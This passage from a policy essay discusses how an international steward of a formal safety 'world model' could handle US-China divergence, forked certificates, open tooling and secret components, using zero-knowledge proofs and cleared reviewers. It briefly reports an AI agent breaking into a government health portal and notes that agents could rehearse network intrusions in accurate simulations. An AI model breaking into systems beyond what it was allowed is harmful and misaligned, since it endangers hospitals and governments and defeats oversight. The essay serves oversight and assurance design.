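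Other features of the panel would suit a steward less well. All 40 members' terms end on the same day in February 2029, so governments could replace the entire panel at once. The panel depends on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, and a steward with the same exclusion would lose authority over any component that a government could describe as military.

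The panel also maintains no model and has no power over deployment. It documents where scientists agree and disagree, which would help in deciding which theories to admit to a credal set, but others would have to write those theories in mathematics and defend the figures. Few countries could do this alone. The panel reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An international steward would therefore depend heavily on these two countries, one of which voted against the panel.

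### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, those two countries announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference may be harmless between diplomats who know what they mean, but somebody would have to define the term in a formal model.

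The incident channel has a similar gap. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement defines an incident and says who will staff each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

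Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" on the same trip. Three days before the meeting, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

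Earlier in November, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a useful start, because comparing tests may show countries where their assumptions differ. But it would be much less than sharing a world model, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers even an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. For now, anyone designing a steward should expect at least two blocs to keep their own world models.

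### When two blocs certify against different forks

The carbon estimates have forked in this way. After 2017, many of the 11 American states that used the figure, including California and New York, kept the earlier federal values. Canada adopted the earlier American method with global damages. Germany's estimate for 2016 was $218, partly because it used a discount rate that declines over time. Nobody could forbid these forks, and they preserved work that the US federal government had abandoned.

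Certificates are harder to keep separate between blocs than cost-benefit studies, because the systems they cover cross borders. Suppose the sensor is down in 0.1% to 1% of pump failures according to bloc A's fork of the world model, and in 0.5% to 5% according to bloc B's. The same controller then passes in A, with a worst-case risk of 10⁻⁶, and fails in B, with a worst-case risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

If B recognises A's certificates anyway, manufacturers will apply in A, much as carmakers could look for the most lenient approval authority. If B refuses, every exporter needs two certificates, and either bloc can use its fork as a trade barrier by adding a danger that affects only imported pumps.

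The credal sets partly solve this problem. A certificate from A already covers every possibility up to 1%, so the manufacturer only has to prove the missing part, from 1% to 5%. A system that passes across the combined range of 0.1% to 5% is safe under both forks, and neither bloc has to admit that the other was right. This works only while the forks use the same language and a checker that both blocs trust, so a common toolkit is worth protecting even after the blocs stop agreeing on the model.

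The forks will also drift apart. If each bloc independently chooses 200 of the model's 2,000 parameters to revise each year, both will have revised about 20 of the same ones after the first year. Reviewers could reconcile 20 figures in a few weeks, but after several years of structural changes, merging the forks might amount to writing a new model. The blocs should exchange a list of differences at every release and mark each as a disagreement about facts or values. They can send engineers to inspect a disputed cable, and leave a difference in accepted risk alone, at least for plants that endanger only their own people.

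The blocs don't have that option with AI agents that work over the internet. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, and an agent certified in A could break into a hospital's systems in B. B could block the service, hold its operator liable or demand to see the model under which A approved the agent. Demanding to see the model may be the most useful of these, but A might consider it a secret.

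### Open tools and dangerous models

ARIA chose to make its toolkit open with the hoped-for global assurance mechanism in mind, since a government is unlikely to trust a rival's certificate if it can't read the program that checked it. Dalrymple's February 2025 call requires teams to publish software under two permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2, and other work under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. Anyone who patents an invention must promise not to use the patent aggressively.

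The licences also let anyone copy the software, change it and keep the changes private, so a defence ministry could run a secret version without asking. That risk is acceptable for a proof checker. People who use an open toolkit do not have to publish the models they write with it, and the same call includes a request for encryption to keep stored models confidential.

In a 2023 online discussion of Dalrymple's consortium, a reader asked whether building those models through an open, multilateral process could speed up AI progress, since others could train their own agents in them. Somebody who had helped explain the plan replied that the models didn't have to be public and probably shouldn't be. The writer conceded that secrecy would make it harder to invite many researchers and to coordinate between countries, and said publication might be acceptable if training in the simulation cost more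 than any other group could afford.

That exception may not last, because computing gets cheaper and publication is permanent. The UN panel notes that nobody can restrict access to an open AI model after its release, and the same is true of a published world model. How much an agent could learn depends on the component. It would learn little of general use from a simulated pump, but in an accurate simulation of corporate networks it could practise breaking in millions of times without anyone noticing.

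A detailed model can also help people do harm directly. A verifier searches for a sequence of events that breaks the safety limit, so that engineers can fix the weakness. An attacker with the model could run the same search and use the result to plan an attack. In the pump example, the dangerous file is the list of plants where one cable supplies both the pump and the alarm. A component about pathogens or explosives could be dangerous even without a list of sites.

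The steward can often publish part of a component instead of hiding all of it. The public version would state that shared power supplies matter, give the default figure of 10% and explain the evidence. The wiring of each plant would stay in a restricted file. Outsiders could still challenge the reasoning, on which most of the policy depends. This would not work for a weapon model whose mechanism is itself the secret.

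### Between publication and secrecy

Tiered access extends this division. Anyone can read the structure of the model and its public ranges, registered researchers can see the exact parameters, and a few people can see site data. Registration gives the steward a record of who downloaded what, but it won't stop a determined thief. Each tier also needs an independent route for appeals, or the steward could exclude its critics by refusing to register them.

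Reviewers with security clearances can examine secret material, much as Florida's hurricane commissioners examine trade secrets. But governments grant the clearances, so a government that wanted a favourable review could clear only friendly experts. The steward should choose reviewers by lot from a large cleared pool and let them publish a dissent that omits the secret details. If two blocs share a component, each could clear some of the reviewers, as long as both were willing to show all of them the same file.

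A third option is a proof that reveals almost nothing. Cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof, and it could work for a secret sensor figure as follows:

1. The steward combines the figure with a long random number and publishes a fingerprint of the result, a short code that nobody can work backwards from. Without the random number, an outsider could compute the fingerprint of 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on until one matched.
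2. The operator, who knows the figure and the random number, produces a proof that the figure behind the fingerprint gives a yearly risk of at most 10⁻⁶.
3. Anyone can check this proof against the fingerprint. They learn that the sensor is down in no more than 1% of pump failures, and nothing more.

An alternative is confidential computing, in which the checker runs inside a protected part of a chip that reports which program it ran. This is easier for large proofs, but outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be in the other bloc. Ammann lists both techniques as relevant to certificates that must stay private, and says adapting them will take further work. She adds that the recipient needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system in question.

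Neither technique shows that the secret figure is right. If the steward entered 0.8% because a minister demanded it, the proof would still be valid. A secret component could also contain a contradiction, which would allow any plant to pass. Outsiders couldn't test for this themselves, so the steward should have to supply a second private proof that some concrete case satisfies all the assumptions.

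Answering repeated questions can also reveal the secret. If outsiders can ask whether the figure is below any threshold they choose, each answer can halve the range of possible values. Ten answers can narrow a range of 10 percentage points to about 0.01. The steward therefore has to limit which questions operators answer.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can still check | What they can no longer check |
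|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The assumptions, the evidence and the proof | Nothing, apart from whether the evidence is honest |
| Tiered access | The structure, the public ranges and the general reasoning | Exact figures and site data, so they can't repeat a plant's calculation |
| Cleared reviewers | Who reviewed the component, and whether anyone dissented | The evidence, and whether the reviewers overlooked something |
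| Zero-knowledge proof | That the hidden component leads to the stated verdict | Whether the component is true or complete |
| Confidential computing | Which program ran and what it returned, if the chip is trustworthy | The inputs, and each step of the calculation |
| Full classification | That an official says the system passed | Everything else |

The techniques work best together, since cleared reviewers can judge whether a figure is true and a fingerprint can show that the government hasn't replaced it since they looked. If the fingerprint changed, the steward could demand a private proof that the new version still allows every possibility in the old one, which would show that the government hadn't secretly removed any.

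A government that wants to classify a component of the model should have to name the harm that publication would cause, accept an expiry date and let a body outside the responsible ministry review the decision. The fast and slow routes should apply to secret changes too. The government could add a secret danger to the model at once, but could use secret evidence to remove a danger only if security-cleared reviewers it did not choose agreed first. A ministry that wanted a system to run would then gain nothing by keeping part of the model secret.
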